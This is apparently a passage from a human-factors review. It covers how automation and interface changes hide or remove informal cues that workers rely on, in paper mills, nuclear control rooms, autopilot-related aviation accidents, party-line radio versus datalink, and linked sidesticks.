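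The operators at both plants had developed much the same ways to cope. They made important information stand out and suppressed meaningless changes. They also used the instruments to produce information that the designers had not intended, and used the interface to reduce how much they had to remember and work out. Roth, in *'Finishing the Interface Design'*, a talk on the same fieldwork, said that operators were finishing the designers' work. One method was to change setpoints and alarm levels. For example, an operator who wants to close a valve when a tank is three-quarters full could move the tank's alarm to that level and turn to something else. He would then be using the alarm as a reminder, though the designer meant it as a warning.

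These findings suggest that losing cues does not always weaken oversight, because a cue's value depends on what else is competing for attention. Piping the sound of every pump into a control room would restore many tacit signals but might make all of them useless. The papermakers had faced the same problem, since they had to pick out the sound of the vacuum from noise that covered most other sounds. A layer that filters out meaningless changes can therefore increase oversight bandwidth even though it removes cues.

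Second, operators also make their own cues if the interface lets them. The Finnish operators especially valued being able to choose and arrange their own displays, and thought they should keep this freedom. A designer who locks every alarm limit and screen position for consistency may remove cues that nobody on the design team knew about.

But the Canadian finding is limited evidence about silent compensation, because asking what makes monitoring hard reveals only the difficulties that operators experience. When a controller masks a leak by compensating for it, the operator doesn't experience any difficulty. The finding therefore concerns signals that reach the panel, and it doesn't show that subtle faults are rare or that people usually catch them.

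*Safety implications of cultural and cognitive issues in nuclear power plant operation* (Carvalho, dos Santos and Vidal, 2006) describes the interruptions and alarms in the control room of a Brazilian nuclear plant, and how informal cues worked among them. Four analysts with cameras and pocket recorders followed operators from five crews for about 24 hours in the control room, while the crews shut down and restarted the reactor, and for 16 hours of simulator training. In one two-hour period the reactor operator answered 30 phone calls. About half were from people asking about the state of the plant, and only a tenth concerned his own needs. Later that night, instrument tests set off one alarm after another and interfered with the automatic system, which blocked equipment the crew needed to cool the reactor. The operator could not tell whether the stoppages came from the tests or from a real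 fault.

The crew also used cues that no engineer had designed. During one shutdown, the foreman visited his operators' workstations nearly 40 times in two hours to see what they and their instruments were doing. Operators judged from tone of voice and posture whether a colleague's interruption could wait.

One such cue misled the crew. They needed a boiler, and boiler 1 had just been through maintenance and testing. The paperwork listed it as available, but an operator had heard from field staff that there was a scaffold beside it, and the foreman would say only that the boiler was "theoretically" available. The operator decided to start boiler 2, which the previous shift had not tested, and it failed to start. He then went to look, and half an hour later he reported that the paperwork was right, because the scaffold was only holding up some pipes and was no reason to leave boiler 1 off.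 AIChE's bulletin leaves out false leads of this kind.

### The price of the old cues

Paper mills were loud, hot and dangerous, and workers who relied on their senses to keep the machine running were exposed to all of it. A fatal accident in 1972 put one of Frogmore's machines permanently out of use. In the oral history interviews, former workers spoke of a lost fingertip almost as a rite of passage. As machines became faster, touching the paper became too dangerous, even though workers could learn from its feel. Machinists appreciated that the German casings protected them from noise and dirt, even though the casings also kept them from hearing the cut.

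The senses were also imprecise. Papermakers licked a sheet to feel how fast it absorbed their saliva, which gave them a rough idea of whether its coating against moisture was right. But they needed measurements to show that the paper met a customer's specification.

Instruments now routinely do some of the most impressive things that experienced staff used to do. Patterson remembered a manager who walked into the noisy machine house and told him which of about 200 bearings had failed. They checked it with a strobe light, and he was right. The manager was "notoriously deaf", and Patterson supposed that he had felt the vibration. Large plants now have vibration monitors on all their bearings. The monitors work day and night and don't depend on an unusually perceptive manager walking past.

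Not everyone had access to the knowledge, either. Steve Fuller estimated that training one's senses took seven to ten years. British papermaking had no formal apprenticeship, so newcomers copied their seniors, who rarely explained what they were doing. Shifts that competed for production bonuses sometimes kept their methods from each other. By contrast, a trainee can read a moisture level on a screen in the first week. Senior papermakers often resisted the instruments, partly because they feared losing status and partly because the early equipment was unreliable. According to Patterson, they accepted the instruments when they realised that these made their lives easier.

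Böhle and colleagues ask whether engineers could design new equipment that still lets workers use their senses. They say they don't want to go back to the old machines, and they acknowledge the strains of conventional work. One modest change, continuously variable speed control, did not require removing the casing. The machinists considered it a major advance because it restored some of the direct influence they used to have through the handwheel.

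### Whether losing a cue made things worse

These researchers show convincingly that people used tacit signals and noticed when they disappeared, but they cannot show that the loss led to more faults, worse paper or more accidents. Neither Krebs nor Böhle and colleagues compared scrap rates, breakdowns or injuries before and after the change. The offices Zuboff studied show signs of damage, such as the fictitious entries, but the collectors made those entries because of work pressure, and a better view of their accounts might not have stopped them.

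Even with good records, the cause would be hard to isolate, because so much changed at once. CNC machines brought casings, higher speeds, more shift work and workers who moved from machine to machine, and Böhle and colleagues stress that these changes reinforced each other. In three of the Finnish plants, one operator took over work that two or three had done. If more faults went unnoticed in such a plant, the cause might be the lost view of the panels or the shortage of people to look at them. Better sensors could also reduce the number of missed faults even if losing that view had done real harm.

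The researchers may also have collected a skewed set of memories. Papermakers whose identity rested on their skilled senses had reason to value those senses highly, and they were looking back on an industry that had largely disappeared. They remembered the bearing that the manager caught. There must also have been thin spots that twenty hands passed over without noticing, but nobody told Krebs about one. Patterson's account of the crew with the wire ridge comes from a man who thought little of them, and it doesn't include their side.

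Direct observation avoids some of these problems but not the central one, as another incident at the Brazilian plant shows. *Human System Interface Design and Operators Cognitive Strategies* (Carvalho, Santos and Vidal, 2008) describes a field operator who noticed a leaking auxiliary tank while walking around during reactor startup. He phoned the control room, where the tank had no alarm and its only level indicator was a chart recorder on a side panel, far from the main desk. The supervisor asked whether they could refill the tank while they looked for the leak. He was proposing to do by hand what a level controller does, except that everyone in the room knew about it.

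The case doesn't show how much the field operator's walk helped, though it looks like a clear success for a person on the spot. The falling level was already on the chart, and someone might have glanced at it a few minutes later. If nobody had, the level could have dropped far enough for the protection system to shut the reactor down automatically, which would have been expensive but is what the system is for. Measuring the walk's effect would require running the same leak many times, with and without the field operator.

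## Accident and incident reports from aviation

A flight data recorder stores the position of an aircraft's controls second by second, so accident investigators can often work out when a fault began, how the autopilot responded and how long the crew had to notice. The researchers in paper mills and control rooms rarely had such precise records. But investigators have only one occurrence of each accident to study, and they know how it ended before they begin.

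### The China Airlines 747

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles lost power in its right outer engine at 41,000 feet. The plane rolled over and fell to 9,500 feet before the captain regained control. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States, describes the accident in *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986). Norman used the case to argue for better feedback.

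The trouble began when the automatic throttle increased power after turbulence and the right outer engine failed to speed up with the other three. An aircraft with less thrust on the right tends to turn and roll to the right. Pilots learn to counter this mainly with the rudder, but this autopilot could not control the rudder, so it turned the control wheel left to its limit of about 23 degrees.

| Time since the engine failed to respond | Control wheel | Bank |
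|---|---|---|
| 0 min 0 s | centred | almost level |
| 1 min 20 s | 7° left | 2° left |
| 1 min 55 s | about 20° left | 3° left |
| 2 min 33 s | 22.9° left, the limit | about 3° left |
| 2 min 48 s | at the limit | level |
| 3 min 23 s | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 3 min 40 s (captain disconnects autopilot) | 20° left | 64° right |

The autopilot kept the bank looking nearly normal for two and a half minutes, much as the water level had looked in the leaking tank. The NTSB concluded that, apart from the falling airspeed, only the wheel showed that control was getting worse. The captain did not have his hands on the wheel and did not regularly scan it. He was watching the airspeed, which fell from 251 to 221 knots. The autopilot's correction added to the loss of speed, because holding the wings level without the rudder makes an aircraft slip sideways, which increases drag.

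If the captain had been flying by hand, he would have had to turn the wheel further and further himself, and the NTSB thought he would "probably" have been more alert to the growing imbalance. This seems right for the first two and a half minutes, but it doesn't explain why he missed the bank after the autopilot reached its limit. The bank then grew from zero to 64 degrees in 52 seconds, and it was shown on an indicator right beside the airspeed dial. The captain noticed it only when he switched the autopilot off to lower the nose faster, at about the time the first officer told him the aircraft was banking. He then became disoriented in cloud and probably made things worse. The NTSB gave the probable cause as his preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

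An experienced relief flight engineer did pick up cues that nobody had designed. He was resting in a bunk at the back of the flight deck when he heard a tapping sound through the structure and asked if anything was wrong, at about the time his colleague discovered that the engine had failed. He went forward and felt the aircraft slip a little, but he discounted this cue because he thought the captain was already correcting the slip.

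### Two fuel leaks

In a February 1987 report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from people involved in incidents, a crew described catching a hidden imbalance in time. It was caused by the fuel leak that Norman discussed. The aircraft had just levelled off at 35,000 feet. The flight engineer was feeding all three engines from tank 2, but the gauge for tank 3 showed its level falling. When he mentioned this, the captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window.

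While the flight engineer was gone, the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. The autopilot had been holding down the leaking wing as it got lighter. The captain told the first officer to switch the autopilot off, and the aircraft started to roll, which confirmed that it was out of balance. By the time the engineer came back and reported fuel streaming from the wing, the imbalance was about 2,000 pounds.

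The fuel gauge alerted the crew, and the wheel then helped them diagnose the leak. Switching off the autopilot worked as a test because the first officer could then feel a roll that the autopilot had been cancelling.

That test works only if the automation has left an imbalance to feel. On an Airbus A330 with a leak at its right engine, the automatic fuel system sent extra fuel to the right wing to keep the two sides even, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus A330-243*. While they stayed even, a pilot flying by hand would have felt nothing unusual. The timing was a possible clue, since this transfer normally happens late in a flight, about 35 minutes from the destination. But the crew were busy with odd engine oil readings while it ran, and a message about an imbalance did not appear until three minutes after the 19-minute transfer had finished.

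### Roselawn and Comair 3272

In most of the remaining cases, an autopilot was flying an aircraft as it collected ice. As little as a quarter of an inch of ice on the front edge of a wing can raise its stall speed by 25 to 40 knots, according to the NTSB's *Flying in Icing Conditions?* (2024), a safety alert for pilots. Ice also adds drag and can change the force needed to move the controls. An autopilot holding a height or a rate of descent will raise the nose to make up for lost lift, and the aircraft slows down unless the power increases.

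On 31 October 1994, American Eagle flight 4184, a twin-propeller ATR 72 airliner, circled near Roselawn, Indiana, for about 39 minutes while it waited to land at Chicago. It spent part of that time in freezing drizzle. The large drops froze into a ridge behind the de-icing boots, inflatable rubber strips that crack ice off the front of the wing. The ridge was ahead of the ailerons, the hinged panels that roll the aircraft.

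According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996), a warning sounded as the aircraft began to descend because it was flying too fast for its extended flaps. The crew retracted them, and the autopilot raised the nose to maintain the rate of descent. When the wing met the air at more than 5 degrees, the airflow behind the ridge separated from the surface. Air normally pushes a deflected aileron back towards the centre, but now it pulled the right aileron the other way. The ailerons moved faster than the autopilot allowed, so it disconnected. Within a quarter of a second the ailerons were fully deflected, and the aircraft rolled 77 degrees to the right. The crew started to recover, but the ailerons reversed again as the nose came up. All 68 people on board died.

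Only about ten seconds passed between the flap warning and the first roll. A pilot flying by hand probably would not have felt anything much earlier, because the airflow over the aileron did not begin to separate until the nose went up. In its findings, revised in 2002, the NTSB concluded that a sudden 60 pounds of force on the wheel would most likely keep a pilot who had no warning or training from recovering in time. The recorder did capture two earlier signs of ice, small increases in drag about 24 and 6 minutes before the roll, but a pilot would probably have had to detect those from the speed or power rather than from the feel of the ailerons.

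The NTSB thought the crew would probably have left the area if they had been able to see the ridge of ice. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, disagreed about who was responsible, finding that the crew had ample instructions on icing and that their failure to leave known icing conditions led directly to the accident. The NTSB had originally put much of the blame on the manufacturer and the French authorities for not passing on what they knew from earlier incidents. It later revised the probable cause to describe the ice, the aircraft's susceptibility and the crew's inability to recover. Neither version of the probable cause mentions a cue that the autopilot hid, so the Roselawn accident supports hand-flying less than its place in the later debate suggests.

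Comair flight 3272, an EMB-120 Brasilia that crashed near Monroe, Michigan, in January 1997, is a better candidate. The NTSB later warned of thin, rough ice that pilots might not be able to see. Airspeed and handling are then among the few signs left, and an autopilot can hide changes in handling. *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing*, a 2009 article in the aviation trade publication AIN, describes a common pattern in accidents of this kind. The autopilot suddenly switched off when the aircraft exceeded pitch or bank limits, and the pilots had to take over in an attitude that was hard to recover from.

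The NTSB therefore also asked for a spoken or other audible warning whenever an aircraft banked or pitched beyond the limits its autopilot could command. This would give a crew less time than a warning about the correction itself. In the China Airlines 747, an alarm triggered when the wheel reached its limit would have sounded 15 seconds before the wings began to dip to the right and 67 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot.

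### A leg against the trim wheel

Some Comair pilots had found their own way to keep track of the autopilot. Thurber's *Icing- and Autopilot-related Incidents* describes another of the airline's EMB-120s, which was cruising in ice at 17,000 feet near West Palm Beach, Florida, in March 2001. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot kept trimming the nose up, then disconnected without warning. The aircraft dropped to 10,000 feet before the pilots recovered, and its tail was badly damaged.

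Investigators then learned that pilots at the airline routinely flew this type of aircraft with one leg touching the trim wheel. The autopilot turns this wheel when it changes the trim, so the pilots could feel it working while they looked at something else. They used a moving part as an indicator, much as the Canadian nuclear operators used alarms as reminders. The habit made sense in ice, because an autopilot repeatedly trims the nose up to hold height as the aircraft loses speed.

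It did not prevent this upset. The nose rose by 7 degrees, which would have turned the wheel about 1.3 times. Thurber doesn't say how long this took or whether either pilot had a leg against the wheel on that flight. A wheel that turns a little at a time is also easier to ignore than one that spins. After the incident, the manufacturer recommended a cockpit notice instructing crews to switch the autopilot off in ice, and the FAA made the notice mandatory. With the autopilot off, pilots could feel the controls directly and no longer had to rely on a habit the designers had not planned for.

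### Air France 447

A pilot can also lose track of what a colleague is doing. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable speed readings, and the first officer in the right-hand seat took over. He pulled back on his sidestick, a small control lever beside the seat. The aircraft climbed, stalled and fell into the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

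In the 747, the two pilots' control wheels move together, so either pilot can feel or see what the other is doing. The sidesticks in the A330 are not linked. When the first officer pulled his stick back, the left one did not move, and his was on the far side of his body from his colleague. Less than a minute before the crash, he said that he had been holding the nose up for some time. The captain, who had returned from his rest break, immediately told him not to climb.

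This exchange suggests that the others had not fully understood what he was doing with the stick. With linked sticks, which researchers have tested in simulators, they might have realized this sooner. But the crew had other evidence that something was badly wrong, including repeated stall warnings and a rapidly falling altimeter reading. In the confusion they did not work out what these signs meant, so one more cue might not have been enough. The automation had stopped flying the plane rather than quietly correcting a fault, and the control movements it left to the crew were hard for one of them to see.

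### From switching off to checking now and then

The NTSB can only recommend changes, while the FAA makes the rules. According to AIN, the NTSB asked the FAA after Roselawn to prohibit autopilot use in icing. In 1998, after the Comair crash, the NTSB asked it to require airline crews in turboprops to fly by hand whenever they activated the anti-ice systems.

The FAA instead restricted particular kinds of aircraft. *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212*, the FAA's case study of Roselawn, explains its rule for aircraft with de-icing boots and ailerons that the crew moves without hydraulic help. Pilots of these aircraft may not use the autopilot once they see signs of severe icing, such as ice on the wing behind the protected area or unusually far back on the propeller hub. The FAA's reason was that the autopilot "may mask tactile cues" of worsening handling.

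Under this rule, pilots switch off the autopilot only after they see the ice, but the feel of the controls is most valuable when they cannot see it. The Roselawn crew, for example, could not see the ridge on their wing. The NTSB's proposal to use the anti-ice switch as the trigger avoids this problem. However, it would also make crews fly by hand in many clouds where the ice was harmless, and it would still fail if they did not realise that they needed the anti-ice system.

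The FAA imposed other measures on individual models. In 2000 it required owners of the Mitsubishi MU-2 to install a device that disconnects the autopilot before it can trim the aircraft into a stall. In 2006 it banned the autopilot in icing on the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine propeller aircraft. But by late 2009 the FAA had not adopted a general rule, and AIN reported no sign that one was coming. AIN asked why a precaution that made sense for the Caravan did not also make sense for other aircraft.

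One argument for using the autopilot in ice is that it reduces the crew's workload. An airline pilot told AIN that flying in ice can be extremely demanding, and that the autopilot is there to help. A crew on approach may have to watch for ice, manage the de-icing equipment, talk to controllers and plan the landing at once. If one of them also has to keep the aircraft level by hand, the crew may miss something more important than a change in how the controls feel. The NTSB seems to have accepted part of this argument. In January 2006, a Saab 340 climbing through ice over California lost 5,000 feet when its autopilot shut off. Thurber reports that afterwards the NTSB again recommended flying by hand, but this time made an exception for "intermittent periods of high workload".

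The exception is sensible, but it makes the rule less effective, because busy crews are the most likely to overlook a slow change in the trim. The China Airlines captain kept the autopilot on while his crew dealt with the engine, and the NTSB acknowledged that flying by hand would have taken more of his time and attention.

As a compromise, an FAA advisory circular suggested that pilots periodically disengage the autopilot and fly by hand in ice or, if they were too busy, watch closely for unusual trim or attitude. The NTSB took a similar position in its 2024 alert, warning that continuous use of the autopilot can keep pilots from detecting ice through changes in trim and control forces. It no longer told every crew to switch the autopilot off, and instead advised them to follow the aircraft's manual, which might call for disconnecting it now and then to feel the handling.

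Periodic hand-flying restores the feel of the controls only at intervals. It needs no new equipment, and doing it regularly also gives pilots some practice, as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. How well it works depends on how quickly the problem develops. The handbook for the Cessna 208B, for example, requires pilots to disconnect the autopilot every 10 minutes in icing conditions. Ice that builds up over half an hour would be present for at least two checks. The China Airlines upset took less than four minutes from the first engine problem to a 64-degree bank, so it could easily have happened between two such checks.

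Disconnecting the autopilot can also be dangerous if an imbalance has already built up, because its correction disappears at once and the pilot has to supply it. The FAA therefore tells pilots to hold the wheel firmly before disconnecting. If pilots check earlier and more often, the correction they suddenly have to make is likely to be smaller.

### What accidents leave out

The alert's example of a missed check shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a single cue. A Cessna 208B met large freezing drops, suddenly banked to the right and went into a spiral dive. The pilot recovered and landed with a damaged wing. He had not disconnected the autopilot every 10 minutes as instructed, but he had also let the speed fall below 100 knots, and the minimum in icing conditions was 130. The NTSB concluded that he would likely have kept control if he had followed both instructions. With the autopilot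 disconnected, he might have felt the effect of the ice through the control wheel, but he could also have seen the low speed on a dial. The alert describes three other accidents and does not list a failure to disconnect the autopilot as a cause of any of them.

Crews can also fail to act on cues they can see. In its report on the 747, the NTSB cited two earlier accidents in which aircraft ran off the end of the runway after landing. In both, the crew had kept using the automatic throttle during the approach even though the speed was well above the one they had entered. Both crews had their speed displayed in front of them. They may have trusted the equipment too much or been slow to take over from it, and more feedback might not have changed that.

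Investigators also judge a crew's attention already knowing which cue mattered. The NTSB could plot the position of the 747's wheel as a single line climbing steadily to its limit. The crew had many other things to look at, and nobody had yet told them that the wheel was the important one. In Norman's simulator replay of the fuel leak, even knowing which cue mattered was not enough.

The 747 case allows a rare comparison because the same engine had lost thrust on two other flights in the preceding four days, at 41,000 and 43,000 feet. Each time, the crew restarted it at a lower altitude and carried on. The NTSB took this as proof that there was enough time to respond. The earlier flights show that the engine fault did not have to end in a dive, but not whether those crews noticed the wheel, flew by hand or simply descended sooner.

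We know much less about the flights on which nothing went wrong. A tired pilot had no reason to file a report if the autopilot kept the plane level until the ice melted. AIN counted 162 deaths in five accidents in which the autopilot suddenly disconnected in ice. To say whether hand-flying would have been safer, we would also need the accident rates per hour flown in similar ice with and without the autopilot.

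Norman noted in 1989 that accident rates had fallen as airlines introduced more automation, and that people usually gave automation the credit. Other improvements in aircraft and training may deserve some of that credit, but the trend makes it hard to argue that autopilots did more harm than good overall. Autopilots may still have caused some accidents by hiding a growing fault. The overall accident rate cannot settle whether showing the crew how hard the autopilot is working would save lives, because airlines can add that feedback and keep the autopilot's benefits.

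## Surveys and simulator tests of cues pilots take from other people

Researchers have used flight simulators to test two cues pilots get from other people: overheard radio talk and the movements of a colleague's controls.

Pilots who share a radio channel, known as the party line, can hear an aircraft ahead report turbulence and switch on the seat-belt sign before they reach it. Midkiff and Hansman (1992), in the MIT study *Identification of Important "Party Line" Informational Elements*, describe how pilots also judge how busy a controller is from the amount of talk, and how urgent a situation is from the tone of voice. Pilots also know their own radio is working when they hear anyone at all.

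*Datalink*, which sends controllers' instructions as text, removes these cues because it addresses each message to a single aircraft. Hansman, Pritchett and Midkiff (1995) point out in *'Party Line' Information Use Studies and Implications for ATC Datalink Communications* that crews who still use voice also lose some of these cues, because they can no longer overhear the aircraft that have switched to text.

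Voice radio also has serious faults. On a busy frequency, crews talk over each other and forget parts of long instructions. A quarter of the more than 14,000 reports to NASA's incident reporting system in 1985 and 1986 involved problems passing information between air and ground. What crews overhear can also mislead them. Neumeier, Mitman and colleagues (1994), in *Flight Deck Party Line/Situational Awareness*, examined incidents in which crews heard something inaccurate or acted wrongly on what they heard. In almost half of the wrong actions, a crew followed an instruction meant for an aircraft with a similar call sign. A text addressed to one aircraft should prevent most such errors.

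### What pilots say they value

Midkiff and Hansman left questionnaires in the mailboxes of 1,500 American Airlines pilots based at Chicago O'Hare, and 184 (12%) replied. The pilots rated each kind of overheard information from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), separately for each phase of flight. They rated reports of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, highest, at 4.87 for the final approach. The next highest ratings were for an aircraft on the runway where the pilot was about to land (4.81), an aircraft crossing the runway before take-off (4.65), braking conditions (4.63) and another crew's decision to abandon a landing because of the weather (4.61). Hearing which radio frequency to use next scored only 2.70 in cruise.

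The urgency in a controller's voice scored 4.22, about the same as many factual items. Pilots were less sure that the party line could reveal a controller's mistake. They rated this 3.9 on average for importance but 3.1 for accuracy, the lowest accuracy score of any group of items.

*Preliminary Analysis of Pilot Ratings of "Party Line" Information Importance*, by Pritchett and Hansman, reports on a larger survey sent to 4,375 private, commuter, airline and military pilots. More than 715 (16%) had replied by then. They again rated windshear and an aircraft on the landing runway as the two most important items, this time in the opposite order. Pilots of every kind valued the party line highly on final approach. Those with less than 1,000 hours of experience, most of whom flew privately, also valued it in cruise, more than airline pilots did.

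In both surveys, pilots with strong feelings about the party line may have been more likely to reply. Recent events may also have influenced their answers. An accident at Los Angeles in February 1991, in which one aircraft was on the runway where another was landing, happened while the first survey was under way. It is also hard to tell from the ratings what pilots would miss most. In the second survey, pilots gave a 5 in 42% of all their answers and a 4 in another 28%.

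### What crews did with it

Midkiff and Hansman then tested whether crews used the information they had rated highly. Seven airline crews each flew three flights in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center, with controllers and "other pilots" talking on the radio from a script. The script contained nine events that an attentive crew could pick up by listening. The researchers used video, audio and control recordings to judge whether each crew noticed each event and whether it acted. The table compares the results with the rating of the closest item in the first survey. Some rows add up to six because the researchers lost some data to technical trouble and a script error.

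| What the crew could overhear | Survey rating | Not aware | Aware, no action | Acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windshear on final approach | 4.87 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Aircraft slow to leave the landing runway | 4.81 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Aircraft cleared to cross the runway during take-off | 4.65 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Light aircraft heading for the holding pattern | 4.22 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Turbulence ahead | 4.06 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
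| Taxiing aircraft not answering an order to stop | 4.06 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Long delays for others in the holding pattern | 4.01 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Crossing aircraft during the climb | 3.92 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Controller forgetting to turn the crew's aircraft | 3.82 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The party line helped in some cases. Crews circling while waiting to land heard the controller give delays of an hour and a half to aircraft below them. Most decided at once to divert to another airport, before anyone had told them about their own delay. All six crews who heard about windshear adjusted their approach speed.

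None of the crews noticed the runway crossing, which was rated almost as highly. Just after they had started their take-off roll in poor visibility, the tower cleared another aircraft to cross farther down the runway, but they were busy setting the engine power and didn't take in what the tower said. Five of the seven crews also missed the light aircraft heading towards them in the holding pattern, because they were working out their fuel and where to divert.

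The table makes the difference between ratings and behaviour look too large in one row and too small in another. All seven crews who heard about the aircraft on their landing runway discussed abandoning the landing and prepared to do so, but the researchers counted only a change to the aircraft's systems or path, or a question to the controller, as action. In the last row, many crews counted as "aware" because they knew that they were in a line of arriving aircraft, but none noticed that the controller had forgotten their turn.

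Hansman and colleagues suggest reasons why crews noticed other aircraft and still did nothing. Separating traffic is the controller's job, and pilots hesitate to imply that a controller has made a mistake. Acting on a misunderstanding could also be dangerous, whereas switching on a seat-belt sign is harmless. The simulator had no traffic display on which crews could check what they had heard. The exact counts are weak evidence because the study tested seven crews from one airline in an unfamiliar cockpit. Even so, it shows that a crew may miss a cue that pilots consider nearly critical if it arrives at a busy moment.

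The aircraft on the landing runway was the only event that let the researchers compare flights with and without the party line. Every voice and datalink crew waited for the tower to order a *go-around*, in which a crew abandons the landing and climbs away. After the order, aircraft took an average of 6.0 seconds to reach the lowest point of the flight path with voice, sinking 48 feet, and 8.3 seconds with datalink, sinking 69 feet. The times overlapped, ranging from 4 to 9 seconds with voice and from 5 to 11 with datalink. The voice crews had overheard the problem developing, but they also didn't have to read a message and could hear the urgency in the controller's voice. Midkiff and Hansman could not separate these effects.

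How highly pilots rate a cue, whether they use it and whether it changes the outcome are thus separate findings. Pilots rated the two runway cues almost equally, yet nobody used one of them, while the other was noticed by everyone and may have saved a second or two.

### The cost of listening

Pilots have to hear many irrelevant messages to catch the few that matter. Background speech can interfere with other work even when people try to ignore it. In *The effects of party line communication on flight task performance*, Hodgetts, Farmer and colleagues (2005) first gave twelve students four simultaneous tasks loosely modelled on flying. Meaningful speech in one ear slowed their reactions to gauges on a screen, compared with silence or the same speech played backwards. It didn't affect how well they held a heading and altitude.

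The researchers then had eight pilots fly landings in a Boeing 747 simulator, with either the full party line or only the radio calls they needed. The pilots reported more workload, frustration and distraction with the party line. They took longer to complete the descent checklist, which involves some discussion, but not the approach and landing checklists. Their touchdown points also varied more, which is puzzling because there was hardly any background talk during the final approach. They read back five instructions wrongly with the party line and three without it, too few to show a difference. Hodgetts and colleagues measured only the drawbacks of the talk, and a fair comparison would also have to include talk that was useful to the pilots.

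Text has advantages over voice. In *Effects of Data-Link Modality and Display Redundancy on Pilot Performance* (Helleberg and Wickens, 2003), 15 flight instructors flew a light-aircraft simulator alone while receiving instructions as text, synthetic speech or both. When reading instructions back, they got 3% of the content wrong with text and 10% with speech. With text, they also kept closer to their assigned course and took 30 seconds rather than 38 to spot other aircraft. Pilots who heard instructions had to look down to write them on a clipboard, which took more of their visual attention than reading a screen did. However, the experiment compared ways of delivering a pilot's own instructions and didn't test the effect of no longer hearing other people's.

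The result may also depend on the cockpit. In *Use of Data Comm by Flight Crew in High-Density Terminal Areas*, Baxley, Norman and colleagues tested 22 airline pilots in two-person crews on simulated flights in and out of Boston. When datalink replaced voice for most instructions, the pilot monitoring, who handled the messages, spent significantly less time with their head up. The pilot flying was hardly affected.

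### Putting the information back

Datalink could send crews some of what they used to overhear. Pilots in the first MIT survey liked this idea, though not overwhelmingly. On a scale from 1 (datalink only) to 5 (voice only), their average preference was 3.03, and it fell to 2.71 if critical party-line information could be sent to the cockpit. They disagreed about whether a collision-avoidance display, which shows nearby aircraft, could make up for what crews would no longer overhear. Of those who had trained on it, 44 were favourable, 45 neutral and 24 unfavourable. One pilot complained that it showed far too many targets near an airport and kept crews from looking out of the window.

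An earlier scheme sent each message to every aircraft within a certain radius. This preserved the content of the party line, but Midkiff and Hansman note that it increased workload, because crews had to read the messages to learn which ones concerned them. Pilots can listen to a radio while doing something else more easily than they can read a screen.

In 2010 Boehm-Davis and colleagues found that some overheard information mattered to pilots' situation awareness, but that supplementary text might make up for its loss. Some of the same researchers, Baker, DiMare and Boehm-Davis (2013), later reported in *Data Communications Human Factors* that workload in that study rose with text.

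A follow-up in 2012 compared the two arrangements directly. In a simulator run on desktop computers, two-pilot crews flew one 40-minute flight with voice and the party line, and another with text that included messages about events along the way. The experimenters interrupted the pilots with questions about their situation, and a former airline pilot judged how they responded to the events. The crews answered about as quickly and accurately with text as with voice, and their workload was similar. The former pilot saw slightly more awareness, discussion and action with text, but the difference was not statistically significant. Crews were also less likely to ask the controller for information when using text.

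These results suggest that text can replace the party line's factual content, at least for events that somebody has identified as relevant. But the experiment was small, so its failure to find a significant difference does not rule one out. The experimenters also knew which events were coming and could write messages about them. In real traffic, a person or program would have to decide which of one crew's problems another crew should hear about. Unanticipated events, for which designers have provided no procedure or automatic response, are the hardest to cover this way. Text also does not convey the urgency in a controller's voice, which pilots had rated at 4.22.

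Text messages can also remove a cue inside the cockpit. Both pilots hear a radio call at the same moment, but one may read a text while the other is looking elsewhere. Baker and colleagues compared three ways for crews to handle messages. Situation awareness was lowest and responses were slowest when both pilots read silently, although most of the differences were not significant. Pilots disliked silent reading because it left out the spoken coordination they were used to, the kind of crew talk that Norman thought would expose a hidden fault. They preferred one pilot to read aloud and the other to check the text. Baker and colleagues recommended that both pilots first read the message silently, so that each understands it independently, and that one then read it aloud. This restores some of the lost talk without a new display.

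### Feeling a colleague's hands

Pilots can also learn what a colleague is doing through the controls, unless these move independently, as they did on Air France 447. Uehara and Niedermeier write in *Influence of Coupled Sidesticks on the Pilot Monitoring's Awareness During Flare* that Airbus chose independent sidesticks partly so that no single fault could disable both. A mechanical link would also have added friction and given pilots more weight to move. Motors in the sticks can now make each follow the other without such a link.

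Before the first Airbus with sidesticks entered service, *Fly-by-Wire Sidestick Controller Evaluation* (1987), by Summers and colleagues, reported a simulator study with 62 pilots. As Uehara and Niedermeier summarise it, the pilot flying responded fastest to a colleague's control inputs when the sticks were linked, both when avoiding a collision and when going around. Pilots preferred linked sticks and said the force communicated urgency, which text messages had failed to do.

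Uehara and Niedermeier studied the *flare*, in which a pilot raises the nose just before touchdown to soften the landing. Twelve experienced pilots monitored recorded landings in a simulator similar to an Airbus A320, with one hand resting lightly on the stick. Each pilot saw five landings twice, once with the stick moving as the recorded pilot had moved it and once with it still. Two landings had too little flare and two had too much, and the pilots could take over if necessary. All twelve said the movement was at least useful for perceiving the other pilot's inputs, and nine called it very or extremely useful. Like the party-line ratings, these are opinions, and the pilots knew what the experiment was about.

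Wolfert (2024), in *The Effects of Haptic Feedback on a Pilot Monitoring's Performance*, measured whether the cue from linked sticks changed the outcome. Twenty airline pilots monitored a colleague in an A320 simulator and had to intervene as their company's rules required. When the colleague failed to flare on landing, the monitoring pilots prevented a hard landing 90% of the time with linked sticks and 10% of the time with independent ones. When the colleague raised the nose too far on take-off, which can strike the tail on the runway, they prevented 70% of tailstrikes with linked sticks and 20% without. They also reported lower workload and better situation awareness with the link.

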